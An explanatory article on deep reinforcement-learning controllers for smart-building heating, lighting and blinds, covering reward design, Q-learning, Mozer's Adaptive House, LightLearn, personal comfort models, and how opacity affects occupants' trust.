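# Deep reinforcement-learning controllers in smart buildings: learning from occupants, opacity and user trust

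## What a learning building controller does

A building controller is software that switches and adjusts heating, cooling, ventilation, lights and blinds. Most controllers follow timetables or rules that a person wrote in advance, but a learning controller changes its behaviour as data accumulate. One way to build one is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network picks the actions and a training procedure adjusts the network according to how earlier actions turned out. Occupants supply part of the data when they come and go, report that a room is cold, or change what the controller has just set (an override). Interest in learning controllers comes largely from the energy they could save. Buildings account for roughly a third of world energy use, and some of that is wasted on heating empty rooms or overheating sunny ones.

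### One winter day under three controllers

One example is a house on a clear Tuesday in January, when it is −5 °C outside at dawn. A heat pump warms the living room, the lights are dimmable, and motors move the blinds on a large south-facing window. Electricity costs €0.20 per kilowatt-hour for most of the day and €0.40 between 17:00 and 20:00. The two occupants leave at 08:30 and normally return at 17:30, but today one of them comes back at 15:00.

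A fixed schedule is a list of times and setpoints, which are the target values, usually room temperatures, that the equipment is set to hold. The list for this house might be 21 °C from 06:30, 17 °C from 08:30 and 21 °C again from 17:00, with the lights at 80 per cent and the blinds down from 17:00. The person who returns at 15:00 has to turn the heating up by hand, and at 17:00 the heat pump starts running hard just as the price doubles. The California Energy Commission (2024) describes ordinary programmable thermostats similarly and contrasts them with newer smart thermostats that can learn occupants' preferences, their occupancy patterns and how long the heating system takes to respond.

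Model predictive control (MPC) works from an explicit model of the building. A very simple one treats the room as a single store of heat:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_o - T}{R} + Q_{hvac} + Q_{int} + Q_{sol}$$

Here $T$ is the room temperature and $T_o$ the outdoor temperature. $C$ is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, and $R$ is the resistance of walls and windows to heat flow. The three $Q$ terms are heat from the heat pump, from people and appliances, and from the sun. Every 15 minutes, for example, the controller takes the latest measurements and forecasts and searches for the cheapest sequence of commands that keeps the room within limits over the coming day. It carries out only the first command, then plans again. On the January Tuesday, it plans to raise the blinds in the morning to let the sun in and to run the heat pump through the afternoon, while electricity is cheap,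 so that the floor and walls store heat for the evening, when electricity is expensive. If clouds arrive at noon, the next plan includes more heating, and if a motion sensor detects someone at 15:00, the next plan starts the heating earlier.

Such controllers have run in real houses. In Purdue University's *Let go of the thermostat*, the engineer behind a 40-day midwinter test describes an MPC system that predicted when the house would need heat, in which rooms, and how many kilowatts it would take. Occupants could still adjust the setpoints.

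A reinforcement-learning controller need not compute a plan while it operates. It feeds the current readings into its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, and the policy returns a command. Any foresight comes from training on earlier days, real or simulated. If heating in the afternoon reduced evening costs during training, a well-trained policy heats in the afternoon, and to occupants the result may look the same as model predictive control (MPC). An untrained policy may instead lower the blinds at noon or leave the heat pump off at dawn, because it has not yet learned which actions work well.

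*Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) distinguishes model predictive control from reinforcement learning by its need for a mathematical description of the building's thermal dynamics, which reinforcement learning can do without. Some reinforcement-learning controllers, however, learn a model and plan with it, as did one of the two controllers that *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested for a month each in an occupied Indiana house.

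Occupied buildings are still the exception in this research. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, cite a survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11 per cent of the reinforcement-learning studies had reached a real building. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.)

### State, action, reward and return

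Reinforcement learning divides time into steps, here of 15 minutes each. At step $t$ the controller receives a state $s_t$, the readings it acts on: room and outdoor temperature, sunlight, time of day, electricity price, and whether anyone is home. It then takes an action $a_t$, such as setting the heat-pump level, lamp brightness and blind position. The house moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the controller receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, a single number that scores the step. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state.

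The standard theory assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This is only roughly true in a building, because no sensor measures the heat stored in the walls. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that designers therefore usually add past measurements, calendar information and forecasts to the state.

The reward usually combines energy cost and discomfort with a minus sign. For a single room, a representative form is

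$$r_{t+1} = -\left[\,w_E\, c_t\, P_t\, \Delta t + w_C\, d_t\,\right]$$

where $c_t$ is the electricity price, $P_t$ the electrical power, $\Delta t$ the length of the step, and $d_t$ the number of degrees by which the room lies outside its comfort band. The designer chooses the weights $w_E$ and $w_C$. Suppose the heat pump draws 2 kW for a quarter of an hour at €0.40, which costs €0.20, while the room is half a degree too cold. With $w_E = 1$ and $w_C = 0.2$ the discomfort adds only 0.10, less than the electricity, and training on that reward will tend to let the room go cool at peak price. With $w_C = 2$ the same half-degree adds 1.00 and training pushes the other way. The occupants never see this number, but it settles how cold their evenings get.

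A controller that maximised each step's reward alone would never heat early, because heating early costs money now and pays off later. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the expected discounted return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets how much weight the controller gives to later rewards. Each further step into the future multiplies that weight by $\gamma$. With quarter-hour steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward four hours away keeps about 85 per cent of its weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it keeps under 19 per cent, which removes most of the reason for heating at 15:00.

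### Measuring discomfort: PPD

A temperature band is a crude measure of comfort, and many designers use the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) instead. It goes back to the Danish engineer Ole Fanger, who related the votes of people in climate chambers to six quantities: air temperature, radiant temperature, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. From these Fanger's equations give a predicted mean vote (PMV) on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and the PMV gives the PPD:

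$$\text{PPD} = 100 - 95\, e^{-(0.03353\,\text{PMV}^4 + 0.2179\,\text{PMV}^2)}$$

The formula predicts that 5 per cent of people will be dissatisfied even at a mean vote of 0, rising to about 10 per cent at ±0.5 and about 26 per cent at ±1. PPD is an estimate for a large group under stated conditions and does not measure whether a particular occupant is cold. Few homes have any sensor for clothing or activity, so designers generally assume values for both.

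### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is the usual starting point for turning rewards into a policy. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it works out a surprise, $\delta_t$, and moves the estimate by a fraction of it:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s_{t+1},b) - Q(s_t,a_t)$$

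$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term $\max_{b} Q(s_{t+1},b)$ is the value of the best action $b$ available in the next state. The surprise is therefore what the step turned out to be worth minus the earlier estimate.

Suppose the estimate for full heating at 15:00 is −4.00. The quarter-hour costs €0.10 of electricity and causes no discomfort, so the reward is −0.10, and the best value in the next state is −3.00. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the step was worth −0.10 − 2.97 = −3.07, which is 0.93 higher than the estimate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate rises to about −3.91. Over many afternoons, these updates carry the benefit of a cheap evening back, one quarter-hour at a time, to the decision that caused it. Each update uses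 only the state, the action, the reward and the next state, so it needs no model of the house. However, the controller must sometimes try an action that currently looks worse, or it cannot discover that the action is better.

### What the neural network adds

Basic Q-learning stores one number in a table for each pair of state and action. Even a coarse description of the example house makes this table too large to fill. With 21 indoor temperatures, 31 outdoor temperatures, 96 quarter-hours, 10 levels of sunlight, 3 prices, and a yes or no for occupancy, there are about 3.7 million states. Combining 4 heat-pump levels, 5 lamp levels and 5 blind positions gives 100 actions, so the table has some 375 million entries. A year contains 35,040 quarter-hours, so visiting each entry once would take more than ten thousand years. The table also treats neighbouring entries as unrelated, so experience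 at 19.0 °C has no effect on the entry for 19.5 °C.

A neural network replaces the table with a function $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Changing the weights to correct the estimate for one state shifts the estimates for similar states as well, so the controller can act sensibly on a day it has never met. In the deep Q-network, the best-known version, training reduces the squared surprise:

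$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\,\big], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b;\theta^-)$$

Here $y$ is the value of a past step, judged by its outcome, where $r$ is the step's reward, $s'$ is the state that followed and $b$ is any action available in that state. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over past steps drawn at random from memory, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights that is updated only occasionally. The random sampling and the older copy both stabilize training, which can otherwise diverge. Other methods train a network to output the action itself, which suits continuous quantities such as the angle of a slat.

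Tabular Q-learning converges on the best policy under known mathematical conditions, but that guarantee does not hold for neural networks in general. With a network, it is also no longer possible to look up an estimate as a single table entry, because every estimate depends on thousands of weights at once.

### Setpoints or direct control of equipment

The same algorithm can work at different levels of a building's control system. Under supervisory control, it chooses setpoints, and an existing thermostat or feedback loop adjusts the equipment to meet them. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that these setpoints are confined to a comfort band and that the controller issues them far less often than the feedback loop takes samples. Under direct control, the algorithm commands equipment such as a valve, fan or compressor. Their review includes an example of each: Brandi and colleagues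 let the algorithm set the supply-water temperature of an office heating system, while Wei and colleagues let it set the flow of conditioned air into each zone.

The choice affects what can go wrong. In the example house, a supervisory controller might set the temperature to 19 °C when the occupants want 21 °C. They are cold, but the heat pump's own controls still hold 19 °C and protect the compressor. A direct controller replaces those controls, so its reward and surrounding code have to cover everything they did. Mistakes with lamps and blinds are less serious, since a wrong brightness is visible at once and takes a second to correct.

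Occupant-centric control responds to the presence and preferences of occupants rather than following an assumed timetable. It does not require learning. A lamp on a motion sensor, for example, is occupant-centric but learns nothing. Lighting can wait for someone to arrive because it responds instantly. Heating takes an hour or more to warm a cold room, so an occupant-centric heating controller has to predict arrivals, and learning can help it do so.

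### Three kinds of opacity

A controller is opaque to the people it affects when they cannot find out why it acted or predict what it will do. One cause is the network itself, since even an engineer who can see every weight cannot tell from them why the blinds came down at 11:00. Another is that the maker, for commercial reasons, does not disclose the method, which could be a deep network or an average of last week's settings. Finally, the interface may show no reasons. A wall display that shows only "19.5 °C" leaves out the price peak that lowered the setpoint, even if the rule behind it is one line long.

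Each cause of opacity needs its own remedy. Replacing the neural network with a small decision tree does not help an occupant whose display stays blank. Publishing the algorithm helps researchers and perhaps regulators, but hardly any occupants. The display can show a friendly explanation while the method remains undisclosed, and that explanation may be wrong.

### What commercial thermostats disclose

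Among thermostats that people can buy, nondisclosure is the most common of these conditions. Google is more open about its older Nest models than about the current one. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* attributes the Auto-Schedule feature to "a series of algorithms and weighted pattern-recognition". Every adjustment counts at first, but later an owner has to repeat a change on more than one day before it has an effect. Auto-Schedule uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once. As described, this is schedule learning, since it does not involve trying out actions and scoring the results. The published rules let an owner predict a fair amount of what the feature will do.

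Google does not name the algorithm in the fourth-generation Nest thermostat, and its *An introduction to learning* says only that the device learns "in a different way than earlier models". Google's help page *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* lists Smart Schedule's inputs as manual adjustments, phone location and the motion sensor. Owners can let changes apply automatically, approve each one as a suggestion, or switch the feature off. Messages report that a preset or a scheduled time has changed.

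The German company tado° says in *From Automation to Intelligence* (2025) that its AI Assist subscription uses deep neural networks trained on heating data from over a million homes. According to tado°'s *What is AI Assist?*, the service learns how fast each room warms and cools and predicts when people will return. Both are prediction tasks that ordinary supervised learning from past records would handle, so a thermostat that uses a deep network does not necessarily use reinforcement learning.

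The Canadian maker ecobee seems closer to the model-based approach. Its *How eco+ is Maximizing Energy Efficiency In Over One Million Homes* (2020) describes machine learning that builds a thermal model of the home from its heating and cooling rates, occupancy habits, weather and electricity prices. The current product page, *Save more on your energy bill, automatically*, also describes a schedule assistant whose proposals the owner can accept, change or save for later. The page does not specify a control algorithm.

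The only explicit mention of reinforcement learning concerns air conditioners. A trade-press notice, JARN's *Gree’s AI ACs Realize Self-adaptive Dynamic Learning and Online Optimization* (2021), reports that a series from the Chinese manufacturer Gree uses an algorithm that draws on reinforcement learning and expert systems. This evidence is thin, nearly six years old, and not about a thermostat. Samsung's *How to use AI Energy Mode in air conditioner* attributes the two-degree shift in the energy-saving mode to "pattern learning".

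Google, tado° and ecobee do not say in this documentation that their thermostats use reinforcement learning, though the thermostats may use it. Until a maker confirms this, experience with these products is evidence about learning thermostats in general. For example, researchers' interviews with owners of early Nest models concern a thermostat that learns a schedule, not one controlled by a deep reinforcement-learning policy.

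### Trust and justified trust

Trust, in the everyday sense, is an occupant's willingness to leave the controller alone. Justified trust is narrower, and means relying on the controller to the extent that it performs well, by accepting its good actions and correcting its bad ones. Suppose a controller takes 100 noticeable actions in a month, and 80 of them serve the household's wishes about comfort and cost. An occupant who never touches the dial accepts all 80 good actions but also the 20 bad ones. An occupant who cancels everything avoids the bad actions but loses the good ones too. Someone who accepts 75 of the good actions and corrects 16 of the bad ones comes much closer to justified trust, although the first occupant would probably score highest on a questionnaire about confidence in the system.

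Occupants struggle to tell good actions from bad ones when the controller gives no reasons. On the January Tuesday, a heat pump running at 15:00 in an apparently empty house looks faulty. An occupant who sees this on a phone and switches it off has made an understandable mistake, and will face the consequences at 17:00. If the controller treats overrides as a training signal, it also trains its policy on that mistake.

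## Using occupants' behaviour as the training signal

A controller that learns from its occupants needs numerical data on their behaviour. Designers have drawn on five sources: whether someone is in the room, the schedule built from weeks of such records, manual corrections (overrides), answers to questions about comfort (votes), and readings from sensors worn on the body. Each source leaves something out. For instance, the record of an override on the January Tuesday would show that someone switched the heat pump off at 15:00, but not that they did so because they thought the house was empty.

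### Presence and schedules

Occupants' presence is the cheapest signal to collect, and most buildings collect it with motion sensors, which miss people who sit still. A UT Austin news item on the university's own lighting research describes lights going out on motionless occupants, and wasting electricity by staying on for a time after people leave the room.

Some controllers allow for occupants who sit still. In *The Neural Network House*, the computer scientist Mozer used a rule that treats a room as occupied, even without movement, until something moves in a neighbouring room that was empty before. UT Austin's *Presentation on LightLearn at the International Building Physics Conference IBPC* describes a controller that detects the Bluetooth signal of phones and wearables. This works for someone reading quietly, but it also counts someone as present when they have gone to lunch and left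 their phone on the desk. Both methods give the controller information about where people are but none about what they want.

Schedules matter most for heating, which has to start before anyone arrives. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, in *The Neurothermostat*, predicted occupancy in a house with one resident by combining a look-up table with a neural network. The table recorded how often the house was occupied at each time of day, given whether it was currently occupied. The network then learned what the table missed, using the day of the week, occupancy at about the same time on recent days, and the share of the past one, three and six hours that someone had been at home.

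On artificial schedules, the combined predictor's error depended heavily on how regular the occupant was. For a perfectly regular occupant, the error was 2% of that from assuming that nothing will change, and for a very irregular one it was 74%.

They also ran the heating controller, in simulation, on eight months of real occupancy data. Its mean daily cost was $6.77, against $7.85 for a constant temperature, $7.49 for heating triggered by occupancy and $8.12 for a thermostat with fixed setback times. These sums include a price for discomfort. With the resident at home, a room at temperature $T$ cost, in dollars per day,

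$$m = 28\,L\;\frac{\max(0,\;|22.5 - T| - 1)^2}{25}$$

where 28 is an hourly wage in dollars and $L$ is the number of working hours a person would lose in a day spent 5 °C away from the desired 22.5 °C. The quoted costs use $L = 1$. A room at 20.5 °C then costs $1.12 a day in discomfort. With $L = 3$ the learning controller still came out cheapest, at $7.05 against $7.85 for constant heating.

The simulation held the outdoor temperature at 0 °C and gave the controller an exact model of the house, so the controller only had to predict occupancy. The results are decent evidence that irregular routines contain patterns a controller can use. They show little about learning preferences, because the researchers fixed the desired temperature.

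A schedule also misses exceptions, such as someone coming home at 15:00. Owners of early Nest thermostats found the opposite error, in which the device treated a one-off change as a new routine.

### Overrides, votes and body sensors

An override shows what an occupant wanted from a particular device at a particular moment. Overriding takes some effort, so it usually reflects a real preference. But it doesn't show the reason, since a person may turn a light off because it is too bright, because the sun has come out, or because they are leaving. In a shared room, the controller may have no record of who made the override, and a colleague who disagrees may not bother to reverse it.

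Votes are a more direct signal than overrides. Occupants usually say whether they would prefer the room cooler, warmer or unchanged, and by choosing "unchanged" they can report that they are content, which they cannot do with an override. But people tire of answering repeatedly, and those who continue may not be typical.

Body sensors avoid interrupting occupants. They measure skin temperature and heart rate continuously and detect differences between two people in the same room, which a wall thermostat cannot. But a raised heart rate can come from climbing the stairs, so a controller still needs occupants' votes to learn which readings go with wanting a change. Occupants also have to wear the sensors and agree to let a building system hold data about their bodies.

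### Silence: content, absent or resigned

Occupants do nothing most of the time, so a controller that learns from overrides has to assign some meaning to inaction. The override log looks the same whether the occupant is content, the room is empty, or the occupant is cold but has stopped correcting a system that undoes every correction.

Dalamagkidis (2007) designed a reinforcement-learning comfort controller that could use direct feedback from occupants. The study modelled this feedback as an intermittent discomfort signal, assuming that people report only when they feel discomfort. Under that assumption, people who report nothing may still be uncomfortable.

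How much silence is worth depends on how readily people complain. Suppose that an occupant who is at home is uncomfortable in 30 per cent of hours, and overrides the controller in 40 per cent of those. Bayes' rule gives the probability of discomfort in a silent hour:

$$P(\text{uncomfortable} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7} \approx 0.20$$

In this example, an hour without an override lowers the estimated chance that the occupant is uncomfortable from 30 to 20 per cent. If the same person becomes resigned and overrides in only 5 per cent of uncomfortable hours, the estimate falls only to 29 per cent, so the absence of an override is almost worthless as evidence of comfort. A controller that scores every hour without an override as comfortable will therefore record better performance as occupants give up. A presence sensor can rule out an empty room as the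 explanation, but distinguishing contentment from resignation generally requires asking the occupants.

### The Adaptive House

Mozer made an early and unusually thorough attempt to build a system that learned from overrides, using his own house near Boulder, Colorado. Few later projects have described so openly how the learning worked. The building was a three-room school from 1905. During a renovation in 1992, workers installed nearly five miles of low-voltage cable for sensors. The control system, called ACHE (adaptive control of home environments), monitored temperature, light, sound, motion, and the position of doors and windows in each room. It controlled 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, a gas furnace, a water heater and two electric heaters. Occupants adjusted things by hand as they would in any house, because Mozer didn't want them to have to learn a new interface.

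Mozer considered training a network to copy the occupants' settings and rejected the idea, since a copy takes no account of energy. ACHE instead minimised a long-run average of two costs:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\lim_{K\to\infty}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{t_0+K}\big(d(x_t) + e(u_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $e(u_t)$ is the energy cost of decision $u_t$, and $d(x_t)$ is the cost of discomfort in state $x_t$. Manual control of the environment counted as discomfort. To add the two costs, Mozer expressed both in dollars, using what he called a "misery-to-dollars" conversion factor for discomfort. He tried basing the factor on lost productivity, as in the heating simulation, and adjusting it over several months according to what the inhabitants were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

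For the lights, *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of University of Colorado lecture slides on the project, gives prices of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity and 1 cent for each device that the occupant adjusts by hand.

ACHE had one component that chose setpoints and another that operated equipment to reach them. Only the setpoint component contained information about the occupants, so the equipment component did not have to relearn if they moved out or their preferences changed. For air temperature, the equipment component used a thermal model to search through possible heating actions. ACHE used reinforcement learning to choose lighting setpoints because Mozer thought an explicit model of people's preferences would be hard to learn.

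### Decisions at events

Mozer and D. J. Miller designed their lighting controller to make decisions at events, such as a person entering or leaving a room, rather than at fixed intervals. This makes it easier to link an override to the decision that led to it. If a controller decides every second, a one-hour visit contains 3,600 decisions, and an override ten minutes in has to count against a choice made 600 steps earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, only about 0.25% of the override's weight would reach that choice. If the controller decides only when the person enters, that decision receives the full penalty for the visit.

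If the system waited until someone entered a room, that person would walk into the dark, so a neural network predicted which rooms someone would enter in the next two seconds. The slides show how the house generated its own training data. Whenever someone entered an empty room, the system took the sensor readings from the preceding two seconds, at quarter-second intervals, and labelled them as leading to an entry.

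The network could err by missing an entry or by lighting a room that nobody entered. The University of Colorado prices each error at 0.1 cent per device, a tenth of the cost of an override.

Separate Q tables then determined the brightness. A single table for the whole house was infeasible because, even with only five levels for each of 22 banks, it would need a column for each of about 2.4 quadrillion combinations.

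### Two overrides, worked through

Because ACHE worked with costs, its Q-learning update has a minimum where the reward version has a maximum:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,c + \gamma \min_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the visit, which is the cost of electricity plus 1 cent for an override. $Q(s,a)$ is now an estimated cost, so the controller picks the setting with the lowest value. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.3.

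In this example, a bank of lights draws 100 W at full brightness, has four lit settings, and stays on for an hour per visit. Each visit is treated as complete in itself, so the term with $\gamma$ drops out, and each decision is charged with the electricity used by the setting the controller chose. ACHE started from the assumption that the occupant has no preference about light, so every estimate begins as the cost of electricity alone. The table gives the estimates in cents.

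| Setting | At the start | After an override of "off" | After an override of 40 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 40 W | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.588 |
| 60 W | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| 80 W | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| 100 W | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.720 |

On the first visit, "off" has the lowest estimated cost, so the controller leaves the room dark. The occupant turns on the light, and the visit costs 1 cent. The controller moves its estimate for "off" three-tenths of the way from 0 to 1 cent, to 0.300 cents. This is just above the 0.288 cents for 40 W, so the controller chooses the dim light on the next visit.

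Suppose the occupant turns that up as well. The visit cost 0.288 + 1 = 1.288 cents, and the estimate for 40 W becomes

$$0.288 + 0.3\,(1.288 - 0.288) = 0.588$$

The lowest entry is now "off" again, at 0.300. Under the plain update, the controller therefore leaves the room dark next time, even though the occupant has just asked for more light. It would try 60 W only after another override raised "off" to 0.510.

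The real system, as Mozer describes it, was easier on the occupant. Each upward correction led to a brighter choice on the next visit, and training took three or four visits. The arithmetic gives the same behaviour if the controller also applies the override penalty to every setting dimmer than the one the occupant rejected. That is a fair inference, since someone who finds 40 W too dim is unlikely to prefer darkness. "Off" then rises to 0.510 at once, and the controller tries 60 W next.

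### Testing the occupant

The search moves upwards from darkness and stops at the first setting that nobody corrects. ACHE therefore learned the lowest brightness the occupant would accept, which may be some way below the brightness they would have picked. It also occasionally set the light dimmer than the setting it currently rated best, which Mozer called "testing" the inhabitant. If nobody complained, the estimated cost of the dimmer setting fell.

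In the example, suppose the controller has settled on 60 W and now tries 40 W, for which its estimate is 0.588. The estimate falls to 0.498 after one visit without an override, 0.435 after two and 0.391 after three. This is below the 0.432 for 60 W, so 40 W becomes the normal setting. The occupant may be content with the dimmer light, or may not have changed it because they were tired or on the phone on those three evenings.

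The price of an override also limits how much discomfort the controller will avoid. A setting's average cost per visit is its electricity cost plus 1 cent times the share of visits on which the occupant corrects it. Dropping from 60 W to 40 W saves 0.144 cents, so if nobody corrects the 60 W setting, the controller will choose 40 W as long as the occupant corrects that setting on fewer than about one visit in seven. It will even leave the room dark rather than light it at 60 W if the occupant reaches for the switch on fewer than 43 per cent of visits.

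Longer visits make this worse. A 100 W bank of lights uses 1 cent of electricity in 83 minutes, so for any longer visit the cheapest policy is to leave the occupant to turn the lights up to full brightness and accept the 1-cent penalty for an override each time. The size of this penalty therefore determines how often people have to get up and turn on the light.

### The 24-day result and Mozer's own habits

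The first published run of the lighting controller lasted 24 days. Recorded costs fell, but a programming error affected the run, so the decrease is a poor measure of what the learning achieved. The lecture slides show a longer run of about three months and some 8,000 events, and plot costs on a scale that ends at 0.4 cents. The system logged events only between 19:00 and 06:59, when people are likely to need electric light.

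Neither run had a comparison group. The discomfort score came from the overrides made by Mozer, who had designed the system and knew how an override would affect it. A resident with no stake in the project might have been less patient or less consistent.

Mozer later described how he had begun to regularise his own schedule to suit the house, which worked best when he came and went at the times it predicted. This makes learning harder to measure, since a falling error rate can mean that the controller has come to know the occupant or that the occupant has become easier to predict. The artificial schedules in the heating study suggest how large the second effect can be. When Mozer and colleagues reduced the simulated occupant's variability from the middle of their scale to a quarter of the way up, the predictor's relative error fell from 0.78 to 0.60 with no change in the method.

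It is less clear whether this is harmful, since many people would accept a steadier routine in return for a warm house. It becomes a problem when the occupant does not notice the change, or when the controller treats the new routine as a preference and keeps the occupant to it.

### LightLearn in five offices

LightLearn, from the University of Texas at Austin, took the same idea into other people's offices. An early version, which the conference presentation describes, ran in a single office. A Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, collected the light level, the position of the wall switch, and occupancy from phones and wearables. During a training phase it built a model of how the occupant and the lighting behaved. From that model it calculated a policy by value iteration, which repeats the following update for every state until the values stop changing:

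$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

$V(s)$ is the value of a state, $R(s,a)$ the expected reward, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the learned probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The controller then switched the light on or off based on the result.

This is reinforcement learning with a learned model, but it tracks so few quantities that it can use a table instead of a deep network. Unlike ACHE, the controller observes the occupant before it acts, so it has less need to turn the lights off to learn whether people object.

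Park, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested LightLearn for eight weeks in five offices, where it learned separate set-points for each occupant. They compared its energy use and hours of unmet comfort needs with those in scenarios based on a fixed schedule and on occupancy alone. They reported that only LightLearn balanced energy use and comfort. Participants rated their lighting as slightly better than before. June Young Park, the doctoral student on the project, said the system saved about 21 per cent more energy without loss of comfort, and UT Austin reported that the lights were on for less time than with motion sensors.

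Five offices are a small sample, and "slightly improved" is a modest result from people who knew they were trying a new system. But unlike the Adaptive House results, this evidence comes from occupants who had not designed the controller. Switch use is still an ambiguous training signal. An on/off switch doesn't show how much light a person wants, and someone who switches off a light at 17:30 is probably going home.

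### Simulated overrides

Collecting overrides from real people is slow. An occupant who corrects the heating twice a week provides about a hundred examples a year, and a deep network can need far more. Some researchers therefore write a program that simulates the occupant. A human-in-the-loop heating controller from 2025 learns from user feedback without preset comfort limits, but its overrides come from simulation. It therefore shows only that a policy can learn from corrections that follow the simulation's rules.

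The rules that govern a simulated occupant's behaviour strongly affect what the controller learns. Suppose that the simulated occupant corrects the thermostat whenever the room is more than one degree from a preferred temperature. The absence of a correction then always means that the room is within one degree of that temperature, and the policy will learn the hidden preference given enough time. If a real occupant with the same preference corrects only one in three such deviations, the controller records a third of the discomfort. With the same reward weights, it will allow discomfort that it would have prevented in the simulation.

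A more demanding test would give the simulated person some of the failings of a real one. For instance, the chance of an override could rise gradually with discomfort:

$$p = \frac{q}{1 + e^{-k(|T - T^*| - b)}}$$

$T^*$ is the person's preferred temperature, $b$ is roughly the discomfort they tolerate, $k$ sets how sharply the response rises, and $q$ is the maximum rate at which they respond. Lowering $q$ each time the controller reverses a correction would model resignation. Performing well with a range of such occupants is a harder test for a policy, though people may fail to respond in ways that no such formula covers.

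### Personal comfort models

An alternative is to learn a model of each person and train the controller against that. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, did this for 14 people from an existing public dataset. The dataset contains heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, the temperature close to the body, weather readings, and the participants' votes for cooler, warmer or no change. For each person, the researchers trained a "Comfort Oracle", a model that predicts the probability of each vote, on the earlier part of the record and tested it on the last fifth.

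The best set of inputs gave a mean accuracy of about 0.72. Across people and inputs, accuracy ran from 0.39 to 0.93, and the high figures are less impressive than they look. One participant's model was right 89 per cent of the time, yet it scored 0 on Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. A model that always predicts the same answer has a kappa of 0. If a person votes "no change" on 89 per cent of occasions, a model that always predicts "no change" is 89 per cent accurate but never identifies when that person is cold. Kappa was close to zero for many of the 14 participants.

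The researchers then used each oracle to train three controllers, which could shift a stand-in for the surrounding temperature by up to five steps either way. The reward was the oracle's probability of "no change" after the action, minus penalties for large shifts, for changing the action and for estimated energy. A contextual bandit looks only at the immediate reward. The others were tabular Q-learning and a deep Q-network. These are the results with the weather of the past hour among the inputs:

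| Controller | Share of "no change" actions | Agreement with votes | Kappa | Predicted comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | 82% | 0.622 | 0.043 | 0.700 |
| Q-learning | 98% | 0.691 | −0.012 | 0.668 |
| Deep Q-network | 39% | 0.442 | 0.129 | 0.678 |

Q-learning agreed with the votes most often because it almost never acted and people mostly wanted no change. Its kappa was negative, which means its agreement was marginally below chance. The deep Q-network was better at identifying when people wanted a change, but it acted in about six steps out of ten, which gave it the lowest raw agreement of the three. Its kappa was the highest, although 0.129 is still weak.

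Ihianle and colleagues also say that Q-learning gives the best comfort per unit of intervention, but that figure is hard to accept. They report an average intervention of about 2.6 degrees, but a controller that acts in 2 per cent of steps, by at most five units, cannot average more than about 0.1.

The experiment involved no room, thermostat or energy meter, as the researchers state, though they plan to test the approach in instrumented buildings. Until then, the comfort scores come from the same oracles that trained the controllers. If an oracle is wrong about a person, the controller learns the mistake and the score does not reveal it. Recorded votes are the only outside check, and agreement with them was barely better than chance.

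## Training a deep policy for heating, lighting and blinds

Votes, overrides and presence readings give a designer evidence about comfort, but before a network can learn from them, the designer must also choose the network's inputs, the equipment it controls, the interval between decisions, the reward and the training method. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, made all these choices for an occupied house in Madrid. They trained a policy in simulation, then let it run the real underfloor heating for nearly two weeks in spring 2026.

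### Observations, actions and time step

The Madrid policy received the outdoor temperature, humidity, wind and direct sunlight, and each zone's temperature, humidity and setpoint. It also received the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump, the electricity the pump was drawing, and the time, encoded as sines and cosines so that 23:30 and midnight have similar values. The first version also used two readings that the simulator supplied but the sensors in the house could not, so the researchers had to drop both and train again.

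None of these readings shows whether anyone is home. The policy could pick up a routine only indirectly, for example from the hour or from the humidity after a shower. A controller meant to follow its occupants needs a presence sensor. It also benefits from forecasts, because heating is slow. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, gave their simulated heating policies 27 numbers, including the outdoor temperature, the sunlight and the limits of the comfort band up to 12 hours ahead.

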